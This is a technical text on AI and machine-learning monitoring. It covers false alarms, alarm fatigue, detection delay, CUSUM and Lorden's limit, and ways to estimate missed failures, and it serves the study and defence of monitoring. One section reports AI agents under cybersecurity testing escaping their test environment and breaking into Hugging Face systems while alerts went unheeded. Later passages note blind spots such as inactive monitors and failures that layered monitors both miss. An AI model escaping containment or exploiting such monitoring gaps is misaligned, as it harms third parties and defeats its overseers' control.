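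*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms under repeated testing. The study used Adult Income, a standard dataset with about 30,000 records and 14 features, such as a person's age. On each of 30 simulated days, five detectors compared the full dataset with a random batch drawn from it, so every alarm was false. The table shows the number of days with a false alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

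| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (KS) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares density difference (LSDD) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

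The PSI sorts the values of a feature into ten ranges and compares the share of records in each range with the reference. Singh used the common alarm threshold of 0.2 for every batch size. With 50 records, each range contains only about five, so chance alone can change the shares enough to push the PSI over the threshold. Tests such as KS account for batch size when calculating how surprising a difference is.

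The study's conclusions about the Bonferroni correction are harder to accept. Singh writes that it substantially reduced false alarms for KS, LSDD and MMD, but the paper's detailed results for these three detectors are identical with and without the correction at every batch size from 50 to 500. The paper also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as about 0.007, which is the value for seven features; the correct value is 0.0036.

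Even without the correction, the KS tests raised suspiciously few false alarms. Fourteen independent tests at 5% should have raised a false alarm on about 15 of the 30 days, and a single test on 1.5, but the average was never above 0.4. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both settings. LSDD and MMD compare all the features at once, so there is only one test a day and the number of features is no reason to correct. The study is useful evidence against using the PSI on small batches, but it does not show the effect of the Bonferroni correction.

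Singh also introduced real changes in the experiment by gradually raising the ages in the data. MMD rarely raised a false alarm, but it did not detect even a shift of 20 years. KS detected that shift on 90% of the days.

### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

The Bonferroni correction requires the operator to know the number of tests in advance, but a monitor may run with no planned end. If each independent test has the same false positive rate, however small, the probability of at least one false alarm eventually approaches 100%. An anytime-valid monitor keeps that probability below a chosen limit α for as long as it runs.

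Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain such monitors through an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is not behaving as expected:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each observation, the gambler stakes the entire wealth on a bet that assigns a payoff to every possible outcome. The bet must be fair, which means that if the system is healthy, the expected payoff for each unit staked is at most 1.
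3. After the observation, the wealth is multiplied by the payoff for the outcome that occurred.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α. For a limit of 5%, that is 20.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1939. With W_t for the wealth after t observations,

P(W_t ≥ 1/α at some time t | the system is healthy) ≤ α.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Because every bet is fair, the expected wealth at any time is still at most 1. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, that alone would push the expected wealth above 1. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every observation without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

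The same method would work for a health check. Suppose a healthy model passes at least 90% of the prompts. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 0.944 for every pass and by 1.5 for every failure. At a pass rate of 90%, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 1.5 ≈ 1, and it is lower at higher pass rates, so the gambler can't expect to profit from a healthy model. If the pass rate falls to 85%, the wealth typically grows by about 1.2% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 245 prompts. The ordinary check uses a similar number of prompts, 250, but its 5% limit on false alarms applies to each run, while the limit here covers the monitor's whole life.

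This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that the decline is present from the start. While the model is healthy and passes 90% of the prompts, the wealth typically shrinks by about 1.1% per prompt. After 1,000 healthy prompts it is down to about 1/54,000, and detecting a decline that starts at that point takes more than 1,100 prompts. The operator can reset the wealth to 1 every week, but then the 5% limit applies to each week separately, and the guarantee is again a rate per unit of time, with an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms.

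Ville's inequality also does not guarantee detection. A bet that always pays 1 is fair, but a monitor that used it would never raise an alarm. The gambler does best by betting on outcomes that have become more common than they should be, but does not know in advance which ones those are. Kurečka and colleagues therefore run 300 betting rules side by side and average their wealth. An average of fair bets is also fair, and the rules that suit the actual problem soon account for most of the total.

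The researchers tested their monitors on 925 combinations of a simulated system, an expected behaviour and a tolerance, running each combination 300 times for 10,000 steps. In each of the 148 combinations where the system behaved as expected, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 5% limit. To measure detection, they used the 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their method missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier kinds of monitor. The comparison excludes runs in which even the ideal monitor raised no alarm, so 5.0% is not the miss rate for all departures from expected behaviour.

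The simulated systems were Markov chains, which move between states at random with fixed probabilities, and agents moving around small grids. None was a language model. To use the method, the operator also needs to know how likely each outcome is when the system is healthy, at least within a range. For a language model, estimating this is feasible for the pass rate on a fixed set of prompts, but much harder for everything that users might ask. If the operator assumes a healthy pass rate of 90% or more and it is really 87%, the 5% limit no longer holds, and the monitor will eventually raise an alarm on a healthy model.

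### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Axelsson expected that low precision would teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. In the journal version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he concedes that nobody had done experiments on this in intrusion detection. He relies on research into power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which seemed to indicate that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. On the assistant service, 92% of the alarms are false. Twenty years after Axelsson's paper, *Cry Wolf* noted that there were still few quantitative experiments on how security analysts perform.

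Hospitals have a similar problem with patient monitors. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. Other studies it cites found that over 80% of alarms require no intervention. Not all of these are false, since a device can correctly report a change that needs no treatment. Alarm fatigue is the resulting desensitization, which makes staff respond late or not at all.

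In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study in intensive care, one nurse said that if the same alarm had been sounding for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the alarm, so the staff did not notice in time. They resuscitated the patient, whose recovery was "less than ideal".

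Interviews show how alarm fatigue can cause harm, but not how often. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites research in which fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%. That supports Axelsson's expectation, although greater fatigue does not necessarily mean more missed real alarms.

When a detection rule in computer security raises too many false alarms, its maintainer often adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer raises an alarm. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. In one case, every upgrade of Microsoft's antivirus program set off a rule that looks for deleted system tasks, so the maintainer added an exclusion for the circumstances in which upgrades delete those tasks.

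Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. They attribute this to exclusions being easier to add than to remove. Adding one is quick, and the person who does it has an immediate reason. Removing one requires finding out why it was added and whether anything now depends on it, and nobody is assigned to do that.

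Dhananjeyan and Kumaran identified the exclusions with a program, which they checked against changes labelled by hand. Its precision was 83% and its recall 91%, so the counts are approximate. The study also does not show that the exclusions were mistakes, because a good exclusion should stay in force as long as the harmless activity continues. They accept that each decision may have been reasonable at the time.

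However, the maintainers do not seem to have been more careful with exclusions where the stakes were higher. The collection covers 329 attack techniques, 84 of them with only one rule. If an exclusion stops that rule from raising an alarm in some situation, no other rule in the collection covers the technique. Exclusions in these rules lasted about as long as exclusions in other rules.

Exclusions change a monitor's operating point over the years. Each one lowers the false positive rate, and some also lower the detection rate. Operators can easily track the false positive rate by counting the remaining alarms, but missed detections produce no alarms to count. An operator who still quotes the detection rate from before the exclusions may be overstating it.

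## Detection delay and its trade-off with false alarms

An operator can usually reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for more evidence, such as one more missed heartbeat, but real alarms then come later. The delay depends mainly on how much evidence each observation supplies, and a result from 1971 gives an approximate lower limit. That result covers only the time from the start of a failure to the alarm, but people also use "detection delay" for several other intervals.

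### Six moments in a failure

A delay can run between any two of these moments:

- Fault: somebody introduces the cause, such as a wrong configuration.
- Onset: the failure begins.
- First harm: the failure first damages something that matters to a user or a third party.
- First alarm: the monitor reports something.
- Human recognition: a person understands what has failed.
- Containment: the failure can do no further harm.

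The order of these events can vary. A monitor may raise an alarm before any harm occurs, or a person may recognize a failure that no monitor detected, as happened with most of Wu's silent incidents. Each interval also depends on something different. A monitor that looks for failures cannot shorten the time from fault to onset, and the time from alarm to recognition depends largely on the people who receive the alarm.

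### OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's later technical report contains enough dates to calculate the detection delay in several ways.

| Date | Event | Days from first harm |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 May | An internal team observes early signs | −46 |
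| 27 June | First alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | −14 |
| 5 July | Second alert; OpenAI takes the affected software offline | −6 |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the compromise begins | −3 |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident | 5 |
| 19 July | Third alert | 8 |
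| 20 July | OpenAI connects the incident with its own agents and begins containment | 9 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one last version of the model family involved | 18 |

The delay from first harm was nine days to human recognition and minus 14 days to the first alert, which would mean that the monitoring gave two weeks' warning.

The negative figure overstates the monitors' performance, because the alert of 27 June concerned earlier activity that OpenAI treats as a separate event. The alert of 19 July is also a poor end point for measuring the delay. New activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered it that day, and at the time nothing indicated a connection with Hugging Face, where the compromise had been over for six days. If an alarm after the end of a failure counts as a miss, OpenAI's monitors missed the compromise.

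An evaluator should define onset and detection in advance, and should also state which alarms count for which failures and how long before onset an alarm can come and still count.

Human recognition was the slowest part of the process. The alert of 5 July came within about a day of the outage that preceded it, and the alert of 19 July came on the same day as the activity, but OpenAI took 23 days from the first alert to understand what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Nobody can know whether stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the compromise. OpenAI intervened after the second alert, but it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and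 the new activity began a day later.

### How much delay is acceptable

Car manufacturers face the same question about electronic faults. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, uses the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The car has to detect the fault and react to it within that interval, so

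permitted detection delay = fault-tolerant time interval − reaction time.

If a steering fault could push a car out of its lane after 300 milliseconds, and the safety mechanism needs 100 milliseconds to act, the monitor has 200 milliseconds to detect the fault. (The figures are invented.)

For an AI system, it makes more sense to start the interval at the onset, because a fault such as Anthropic's compiler bug can lie dormant for months. In the Hugging Face incident, the activity began on 8 July and caused its first harm three days later. OpenAI took its first containment measures a day after the alert of 19 July. With the same reaction time, an alarm would have had to come within two days of the start to prevent that harm. However, the standard specifies the shortest possible interval, and other agents might have caused harm in less than three days.

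Many failures of language models have no single hazardous event, because each wrong answer does a little harm. The operator can then derive the permitted delay from the total harm they can accept. Suppose the assistant service gives 100,000 responses a day, and the share of faulty responses rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is 400 additional faulty responses a day. An operator who can accept 100 of them has six hours from onset to containment. If restoring the previous version takes two hours, four hours remain for the monitor to detect the failure.

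Sometimes the operator can give the monitor more time instead of speeding it up. A chat service could hold back each piece of text until the monitor has read the next 50 tokens. A monitor that detects an invented claim within 50 tokens could then stop the user from seeing it, although every user would wait slightly longer for the text.

The monitor's own computing time also adds to the delay, but evaluations that measure delay in steps or tokens leave it out. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two monitors for robots. One, a small network, took 0.001 seconds per step on a graphics processor. The other, which asked a vision-language model whether the robot was failing, took 2.3 seconds per step. If the robot keeps moving while the monitor runs, an alarm for the correct step can still come too late.

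### Averages that leave out the misses

Suppose an evaluator tests two monitors on the same ten failures, five of them obvious. One monitor detects only the obvious failures, each after 1 hour, while the other detects all ten, each after 5 hours. If the evaluator averages delay over detected failures only, the first monitor appears five times as fast because the five failures it misses are left out of its average. A developer could even improve a monitor's average by making it ignore difficult failures.

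Detection delay should be reported as the share of all failures that a monitor detects by a deadline, with undetected failures kept in the count. Suppose that, out of ten failures, one monitor detects five within 4 hours and no more by 6 hours, while a second detects none within 4 hours but all ten within 6 hours. The first monitor is better if the permitted delay is 4 hours, and the second is better if it is 6 hours. A curve of the share detected against time shows the result for every deadline. Ten failures are too few for a precise estimate, though, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 10 runs from 19% to 81%.

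The same distortion appears in published results. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested monitors that read a model's response token by token and try to detect where it begins to make unsupported claims. The test used 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked unsupported passages, and 943 of the responses contained at least one. Every monitor averaged 100 tokens between false alarms.

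| Monitor | Average delay among detected onsets | Share of onsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, scores each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, score each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network that accumulates evidence | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The network had the shortest delay but detected the fewest onsets. The decision trees may have a longer average delay partly because they detected some difficult cases that the network missed. Itkin therefore also reports an average that includes the misses, counting each one as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response. This raises the average to between 56 and 66 tokens.

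*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the failure of a training run, measures the lead time between alarm and failure and counts a miss as zero. It measures false alarms in the same unit, as the share of a healthy run's computing budget lost when a false alarm stops the run. In one result, about 20% of healthy runs had false alarms, and the average healthy run lost 17% of its budget to them.

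*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), which also concerns training, marks a monitor that stays silent for 600 steps as "censored", meaning only that its delay exceeds 600. That is the most accurate description, but censored values cannot simply be averaged. Assigning each miss a fixed penalty makes an average possible, but the result depends on the penalty. If Itkin's responses had been twice as long, each miss would have received a larger penalty although the monitors were no worse. Reporting the share of failures detected by a deadline avoids this problem, provided that the evaluator watches every failure at least until then.

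### Alarms before the onset

Park and colleagues' own measure of delay shows how a monitor can appear early while missing many failures. Their monitor watches robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They define the normalized lag as

lag = average over detected failures of (onset time − alarm time) / length of the run.

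A positive value means that the alarm came early. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, determined the onsets from recorded videos.

The table shows results for π0, one of the robot models, on simulated household tasks that were also used to develop the monitors. SAFE-LSTM is an earlier monitor. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm.

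| Monitor | Lag | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-LSTM | +0.196 | 0.774 | 0.663 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.078 | 0.885 | 0.693 |

SAFE-LSTM has a much better lag, with alarms about 20% of the run's length before the onset, but the lag includes only detected failures. If the success rate on these tasks was close to the published overall rate of 84.2%, the accuracy figures imply that SAFE-LSTM detected about two thirds of the failures and Hide-and-Seek more than four fifths.

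Time-weighted accuracy includes missed failures. Each detected failure scores one minus the fraction of the run that had passed at the alarm, and each missed failure scores zero. The measure averages these scores over all failures, then averages the result with the share of successful runs that had no false alarm. The ranking reverses on this measure, partly because Hide-and-Seek also raised fewer false alarms.

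Another weakness of the lag is that it averages positive and negative values, so an alarm that comes far too early can cancel out one that comes far too late. A monitor could have a lag of zero without ever raising an alarm near the onset.

Time-weighted accuracy is also flawed, because it measures time from the start of the run rather than from the onset of the failure. An alarm at the first step earns almost full credit even if the robot works correctly until just before the end. Such an alarm may be a coincidence. Park and colleagues set their thresholds to allow false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs, so some runs that later fail will also have spurious alarms, which the measure counts as early detections.

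*Detection Is Not Early Warning* compares each monitor with a random one to test whether its early alarms could be due to chance. The random monitor flags each token with the same small probability, set so that it raises false alarms on as many healthy responses as the real monitor is allowed to. If the random monitor raises an alarm before the onset as often as the real one does, the real monitor's early alarms are not evidence that it can predict the onset.

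The failure in these tests was repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop until it reaches its token limit. With false alarms allowed on 5% of healthy responses, probes that read the internal activity of Apertus and Llama did much better than random alarms. Their median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. On Mistral, the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. None of the six simpler rules gave early warnings much more often than random alarms did.

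The researchers also ranked 27 probes by AUC, which measures how well a probe separates whole failing responses from healthy ones, and by how much of the text just before the onset each probe flagged. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.33, where 1 means the same order). A developer who picks the probe with the best AUC may therefore get less warning than another probe would give.

Any error in the labelled onset carries over into all of these figures. A language model proposed the start of each loop, and human reviewers checked it. The reviewers kept the proposed position for 74% to 92% of the failures they confirmed, depending on the model and test set.

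### Page's CUSUM procedure

The monitors described so far use different signals, so comparing them does not show whether any of them is as fast as it could be. Statisticians study this question under the name quickest change detection. A monitor receives a sequence of observations whose probability distribution changes at an unknown time, and it should raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change without too many false alarms.

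The standard method is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs the probability of each possible observation before the change, p₀, and after it, p₁. The monitor works as follows:

1. Start with a sum of zero.
2. For each new observation x, calculate ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)). The result is positive if x is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely.
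3. Add the result to the sum. If the sum is now below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum reaches the threshold h.

In one line, with S_t for the sum after t observations,

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t))).

Returning to the assistant service, we assume for now that somebody immediately and correctly labels every response as faulty or healthy. The share of faulty responses is 0.1% before the change and 0.5% after. A faulty response adds ln(0.005 / 0.001) = 1.609 to the sum, and a healthy one subtracts 0.004, so about 400 healthy responses cancel one faulty one. Before the change, 1,000 responses lower the sum by about 2.4 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the change, 1,000 responses raise it by about 4.1 on average.

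CUSUM's sum is in effect the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, except that it is reset to zero, its starting value, whenever it would fall below that. The reset avoids the anytime-valid monitor's slow response to a failure after a long healthy period. But it also means the operator can control only how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever having one.

Practitioners often find thresholds hard to set, according to *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 practitioners. CUSUM has a simple rule for setting them. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a threshold of h produces an average of at least e^h observations between false alarms, so if the required average is γ, h = ln(γ) is always high enough. For one false alarm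 per 30 days at 100,000 responses a day, γ is 3 million and the threshold is 14.9, which ten faulty responses in quick succession would reach.

### Lorden's limit

The delay after a change depends partly on luck. If a few faulty responses happen to come just before the change, the sum is already high and the alarm comes sooner. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden, some of whose early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, removed this element by considering the worst case. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe this work as fundamental to the field. Lorden's criterion is

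worst-case delay = the largest average delay over all possible moments of change and all possible observations before the change.

For CUSUM, the worst history before a change is one that leaves the sum at zero. The criterion is deliberately pessimistic. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a less pessimistic version by Moshe Pollak, which still assumes the change comes at the worst moment but averages over the observations before it.

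Lorden showed that when γ is large, no monitor can have a worst-case delay much below

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D,

measured in observations. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average amount that one observation adds to the CUSUM score after the change:

D = Σ p₁(x) × ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)), summed over all possible observations x.

In the formula, ln(γ) is the height the sum has to reach, and D is the average amount that each observation after the change adds to it. Lorden also proved that CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for any γ, as *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) recounts.

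For the correctly labelled responses,

D = 0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 = 0.00406.

The delay is therefore 14.9 / 0.00406, or about 3,680 responses, which takes 53 minutes. In practice, nobody labels 100,000 responses a day by hand. The operator could instead use alarms from the monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, whose precision on this service was only 8.3%. It flags 1.089% of responses before the change and 1.445% after it. Alternatively, people could label a random sample of 1,000 responses a day. All three methods average 30 days between false alarms.

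| Observations | Number per day | D per observation | ln(γ) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels on all traffic | 100,000 | 0.00406 | 14.9 | 53 minutes |
| Alarms of the imperfect monitor | 100,000 | 0.00053 | 14.9 | 6.7 hours |
| Perfect labels on a sample | 1,000 | 0.00406 | 10.3 | 2.5 days |

An imperfect monitor that reads everything detects a decline in quality about nine times as fast here as perfect reviewers who read 1% of the traffic. Each of the monitor's decisions carries about an eighth as much information as a correct label, but it makes a hundred times as many. The reviewers would also need time to label the traffic they read, which the table leaves out. Their labels are still useful for checking that the monitor's false positive rate has not changed, since a higher rate would look like a decline in quality.

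The formula also shows that making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Extending the average time between them from 30 days to a year adds 9 minutes with perfect labels and just over an hour with the imperfect monitor. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Even with perfect labels, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes 9.3 hours, because each response then supplies less than a tenth as much evidence.

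These delays are approximate, because the limit is exact only as γ grows towards infinity. The threshold ln(γ) is also very cautious. With perfect labels, a more exact calculation puts false alarms more than 50 years apart at a threshold of 14.9. Lowering the threshold to about 8.4 would give the intended average of 30 days between false alarms and reduce the delay from 53 to about 28 minutes. With thresholds tuned the same way, the imperfect monitor would take about 3 hours and the labelled sample about 20 hours. The formula is useful for comparing designs, but an operator should set the threshold by simulation or from a long run on healthy traffic.

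This matters in practice if the permitted delay is four hours. The imperfect monitor is usually too slow with the cautious threshold. With the tuned threshold, its average delay is within the limit, but individual delays vary so much that it would meet the deadline only about four times in five.

A detection delay measured in samples has to be converted into time before anyone can judge it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which is two months for a monitor that takes one sample a day and one second for one that takes 60 a second.

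### Why real monitors are slower

Itkin applied Lorden's limit to the detection of unsupported claims. The monitors read 33 features of each token, including the probability that the model gave it. Itkin estimated a divergence of about 3.5 between tokens in supported and unsupported passages, so for an average of 100 tokens between false alarms,

delay ≈ ln(100) / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens.

The recurrent network took 11.5 tokens, counting only the onsets it detected. Itkin traces most of the difference to the network's score, which reduced the 33 features to a single number and cut the information per token from 3.5 to 0.78. With 0.78, the formula gives 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because the formula assumes independent observations and long delays, whereas the network's scores for neighbouring tokens were strongly correlated and its delays were short.

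Recalibrating the score did not help, because multiplying every score by the same number changes the threshold but not the information the scores carry. Adding another feature, a comparison of the response with five others from the same model, brought no measurable gain either. The figure of 3.5 is an estimate that depends on simplifying assumptions. Another method gave 2.8, which would raise the limit to about 1.6 tokens.

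The allowed rate of false alarms was also very high. Responses have about 120 tokens on average, so one false alarm per 100 tokens averages more than one per response without unsupported claims. To limit false alarms to about 1% of such responses, γ would have to be around 12,000. At 0.78 per token, the formula then gives a delay of 12 tokens. But an unsupported passage lasts only about 11 tokens on average, so it would often end before the monitor raised an alarm.

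CUSUM's guarantees assume that the change is permanent, just as the original heartbeat measures assume that a crash is permanent. The delay formula therefore can't be used to estimate how often a monitor misses short failures.

### Changes that are gradual or of unknown size

CUSUM also requires the operator to specify in advance what the failure will look like. If the operator designs it for a rise to 0.5%, it adds 1.609 to the sum for each faulty response and subtracts 0.004 for each healthy one, whatever the real change is. The sum then tends to rise only if more than about 0.25% of responses are faulty. If the share doubles to 0.2%, the sum still tends to fall, and the monitor raises an alarm only when faulty responses happen to cluster. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows the same effect in simulated data and warns that it makes the delay very long.

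The table compares two designs on the assistant service, with perfect labels and the cautious threshold of 14.9 for both.

| Real faulty share after the change | CUSUM designed for 0.5% | CUSUM designed for 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 0.2% | about 2.5 days | 9.3 hours |

A monitor designed for the smaller change detects a large change about half an hour later, and a small change about two days sooner, than one designed for the larger change. An operator who does not know how large the change will be should therefore design for the smallest change worth detecting.

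Another option is to run several CUSUMs side by side, each designed for a different size of change, and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. Lorden proved that this is also close to optimal for large γ if the real change is one of those sizes. With five CUSUMs, raising the threshold by ln(5) ≈ 1.6 is enough to offset the additional false alarms, and detecting the rise to 0.5% then takes about six minutes longer.

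Neither approach helps if the operator has the wrong baseline, which can cause false alarms here as it does in an anytime-valid monitor. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the operator may also have to rebuild the baseline after a real change, because guarantees based on the old one may no longer hold. The paper also suggests that a monitor for a stream of interactions with a language model may have to compare each observation with what would be expected from the preceding ones, and allow for behaviour that continues to shift after the first change.

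The formula fails more fundamentally for a gradual change, because there is no single p₁ and therefore no single D. Suppose the faulty share climbs steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% over ten days. The CUSUM designed for 0.5% accumulates little at first and would typically take three to four days to raise an alarm. The one designed for 0.2% would take about two days. For a sudden rise to 0.5%, they need only 53 minutes and 1.5 hours, respectively.

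Even these delays depend on what counts as the onset. If the operator tolerates a faulty share of up to 0.3%, the rise counts as a failure only from the fifth day, and both alarms come before the onset. An evaluator who tests a monitor on gradual changes should therefore state how fast the faulty share rises and what counts as the onset, and then report the share of these changes that the monitor detects by the deadline.

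## Missed failures and how to estimate them

An operator who looks only at alarms cannot count missed failures, because a missed failure raises no alarm. A month without alarms may mean that nothing failed, that the monitor missed every failure, or that the monitor stopped working without anyone noticing.

Reviewing the alarms does not solve the problem. Suppose the operator of the assistant service goes through a day's alarms and confirms that 90 of them are real failures. Because

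confirmed failures = all failures × detection rate,

there may have been 100 failures that day and a detection rate of 90%, or 900 failures and a detection rate of 10%. To find out, the operator needs evidence that does not come from the monitor's own alarms. The operator can audit cases that the monitor did not flag, cause failures deliberately, compare the monitor with a second one, or compare it with what people report.

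### Auditing unflagged cases

The monitor in this example detects 90% of faulty responses and has a false positive rate of 1%. It leaves 98,911 responses a day unflagged, and 10 of them are faulty. The operator, who does not know how many are faulty, asks reviewers to read a random 1,000 of the unflagged responses. The reviewers will probably find no faulty responses, because about 90% of such samples contain none.

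If a share p of the unflagged responses is faulty, the probability of finding no faulty ones among n of them is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which states that after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 responses with no failures, the bound is about 0.3%.

A bound of 0.3% sounds reassuring until the operator converts it into a detection rate. It allows for up to 297 missed failures among the 98,911 unflagged responses, so the audit shows only that

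detection rate ≥ 90 / (90 + 297) = 23%.

At two minutes per response, the reviewers have spent 33 hours on this, and the true detection rate is 90%.

For a useful estimate, reviewers have to read far more responses. If they audit 1,000 a day for 100 days, they find about 10 missed failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 83% to 95%. This audit takes about 3,300 hours, nearly two years' work for one person.

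The method also assumes that reviewers recognise a faulty response when they read one. If they overlook 30% of the faulty responses, the operator underestimates the misses by 30%. Marking healthy responses as faulty distorts the estimate more, because nearly all the responses they read are healthy. If reviewers wrongly marked only 0.1% of healthy responses, the monitor would appear to miss about 109 failures a day instead of 10, and the operator would estimate a detection rate of 45%. A second person should therefore check every supposed miss.

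Missed failures often have scores just below the monitor's alarm threshold, so reviewers can find more of them with the same amount of reading if they read a larger share of the responses there. In the table, the reviewers again read 1,000 responses in a day, but 500 of them come from the 2,000 unflagged responses with the highest scores. The split of the 10 missed failures between those 2,000 responses and the other unflagged responses is invented.

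| Unflagged responses | Number | Faulty | Reviewed | Faulty responses found, on average | Each one found represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 8 | 500 | 2 | 4 |
| All lower scores | 96,911 | 2 | 500 | 0.01 | 194 |

The reviewers now find about two missed failures a day instead of one every ten days. To correct for the uneven sampling, the operator counts each failure found near the threshold as 4 failures and each one found elsewhere as 194, because each reviewed response represents that many responses. Without this correction, the audit would greatly exaggerate the miss rate.

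Sampling near the threshold is a quick way to prove that a monitor misses failures, but it does not help to prove that the monitor misses few. If the reviewers read all 2,000 responses near the threshold and find eight faulty ones, the detection rate that day cannot have been higher than 90 / 98, or 92%. But if they read 500 responses with lower scores and find nothing, there could still be about 580 missed failures among all the lower-scoring responses, nearly twice the total that the uniform sample allowed for. Any kind of failure that the monitor cannot recognise would also be among these responses, because the monitor gives it a low score. Every audit should therefore include some low-scoring responses, even though the reviewers will rarely find failures among them.

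OpenAI uses an audit of this kind in the monitoring system for AI agents that it described on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system's first layer consists of probes that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes leave unflagged for further review. It says it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company expects of the model.

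On the assistant service, a 5% sample would contain about 4,950 responses a day and one missed failure every two days. People can't read that many responses, and in OpenAI's system the next layer is another AI model. Reviewing the sample this way can reveal failures that the probes miss and the reviewing model catches, but failures that both miss remain uncounted unless people also audit the responses that the reviewing model passes.

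### Causing failures on purpose

With fault injection, the evaluator introduces failures deliberately and so doesn't have to search for rare ones. Its most basic use is to test whether the monitor can raise an alarm at all. An engineer can cut off the monitor's input, give it an empty file, or send it an obviously wrong response. Wu ran such a test and discovered that 67 checks had silently run an empty command and passed for months.

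A monitor that receives no data should report that it has no data, because a report of "no failure" would look the same as one from a healthy system. An operator can test the monitor every day with one known faulty response, and will then notice within a day if it stops working. The test alert should go all the way to the engineer's pager, to check that alerts are delivered. It should also be labeled as a test, so that nobody responds to it as an emergency or counts it as a real failure.

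The operator should run this test in every environment where the system operates. OpenAI acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. Introducing a harmless failure in that environment would have revealed the gap beforehand, but the same monitors would have passed the test elsewhere.

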